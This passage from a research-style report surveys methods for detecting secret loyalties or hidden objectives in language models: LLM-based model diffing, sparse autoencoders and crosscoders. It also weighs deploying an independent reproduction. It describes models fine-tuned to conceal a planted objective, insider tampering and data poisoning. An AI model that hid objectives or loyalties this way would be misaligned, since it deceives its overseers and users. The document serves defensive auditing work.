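| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | All five models identified | Yes, two unlabelled models |

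In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. An AI model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and another step turned each group into a hypothesis such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

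The method found the harmful advice when it was used to compare a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice with its parent. The hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but identified the right model every time it applied. With a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman, the method found shorter and less accurate answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but missed the assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed it.

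With a reseeded reproduction in place of the parent, the list would also contain differences due to seeds. Adding more reproductions would filter these out only slowly. Suppose the original shows more of some innocent behaviour than the first of n reproductions. If both are honest, the chance that it also shows more than each of the other n − 1 reproductions is 2/(n + 1). With five reproductions, a third of the innocent differences would remain, or more if the agent began with the largest ones.

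### Comparing internal representations

A model could keep an assumption hidden in its answers and still represent it internally, so auditors might look there too. While a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that learns to break each list h into a few recognisable parts:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z gives the strength of that feature in the current activations. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers label a feature, for example "Taiwan" or "legal language", after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

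An SAE works best for comparing two models with a common parent. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's directions only moderately, so an SAE trained on the parent can often describe the activations of both. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the reward-model objective in Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model to conceal it. Questioning the model no longer revealed the objective, but an SAE trained on the original Llama had a feature that activated when the altered model followed one of the quirks. In the original Llama, the same feature responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers did not test whether an auditor would have understood what it indicated in the altered model.

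Models from separate pretraining runs may represent the same concept in different directions, just as their internal units may be in a different order. A crosscoder deals with this by learning one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, d_A for model A and d_B for model B. Their lengths show which model uses the feature:

R = |d_A| / ( |d_A| + |d_B| )

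A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means that model A uses it almost exclusively. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the same measure to saved versions from a single pretraining run to see when features appear. An auditor could similarly use it to find out when a suspicious feature appeared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used crosscoders to compare Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and found political leanings in both. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, so they reserved some features for each model alone. One of Qwen's reserved features represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one of Llama's represented American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made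 the model's answers more truthful. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

This is encouraging, because a secret loyalty to a government might look similar. But the researchers already suspected such leanings from earlier work, and most of the features the crosscoder assigned to one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using it as a first screening and then testing each candidate. In a comparison with a reproduction, a crosscoder of this design would fill the reserved places even if both models were honest, so the auditors would first need to run it on two honest reproductions to learn what it normally finds.

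The tool's results can also vary with its own random seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder three times on the same two models. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two.

SAEs show the same problem, but its extent varies widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share was 91.8% for SAEs with 512 features and 54.5% for SAEs with 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched when a match required each feature to be the other's closest counterpart.

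In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the SAE's seed. They found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The stable features carried most of the information that GPT-2 used for its predictions, while the unstable ones were rarer and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activations in each SAE, but the SAEs divided that region into features differently.

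An auditor can handle this instability more easily than the variation between language models trained with different seeds, because an SAE takes far less compute to train than a language model. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, with almost no loss of accuracy. An auditor could likewise train several SAEs with different seeds and ignore any difference that appears with only one of them. This would remove noise from the SAEs but not the differences between honest models.

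*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four small models trained with different seeds. Their large-scale internal structure was very similar, though one part of it developed differently across the models. *SharedSAE* (2026) used a single set of features for four different language models and found that 88 of 90 features had the same meaning in all of them. These results suggest that honest reproductions would share most common concepts, but they don't show how often two reproductions would differ in a feature for one particular politician.

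Rare loyalties are also hard to find this way. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, that is 100,000 conversations, so a loyalty that activates in one conversation in a million would probably not activate in any of them. The crosscoder could then learn a feature for the loyalty only if the model also represented its principal unusually at other times, or if the auditors had guessed the activation condition and included conversations that met it.

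### Deploying the reproduction instead

A second team that trusts its own reproduction could deploy that model instead of comparing it with the original. This would add no training cost, since even the simplest comparison requires one reproduction, at about half a billion dollars based on Grok 4's estimated training cost. Users would lose little because honest runs get similar test scores.

This would remove many loyalties that no comparison could find. If an insider added an unrecorded training step, swapped the finished file or edited a signature check into the weights, an honest reproduction would lack the resulting loyalty, however weak it was or however rarely it activated. Nobody would need to measure how much models vary between seeds. A new seed would also undo an insider's choice of the most favourable run.

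Besides retraining the model, the second team would have to repeat the safety testing, which might delay the release by months. The developer would also have to give the second team its data and code, which creates another opportunity for theft. Developers update their models often, so the second team would need to repeat its work on every update or accept that later changes come from the people it does not trust.

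Users would also have to trust the second team, which could have its own insider. If the suspect is a chief executive who controls both teams, retraining inside the company achieves little. For especially sensitive decisions, an organisation could run both models and have a person review any case where their outputs differ. Tampering with one model would then not be enough to decide a case, although differences caused only by the random seed would add to the reviewers' work.

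Poisoned data would defeat the plan, because a reproduction trained on the same data could acquire the loyalty it was supposed to lack. The team could write its own fine-tuning data, but it would have to redo much of the work that makes the original useful, and poisoned pretraining data could still affect its model.

If the developer deployed the reproduction, it would also still not know whether the original was disloyal. It would need to find this out if the original had already written code or training data for its successors.
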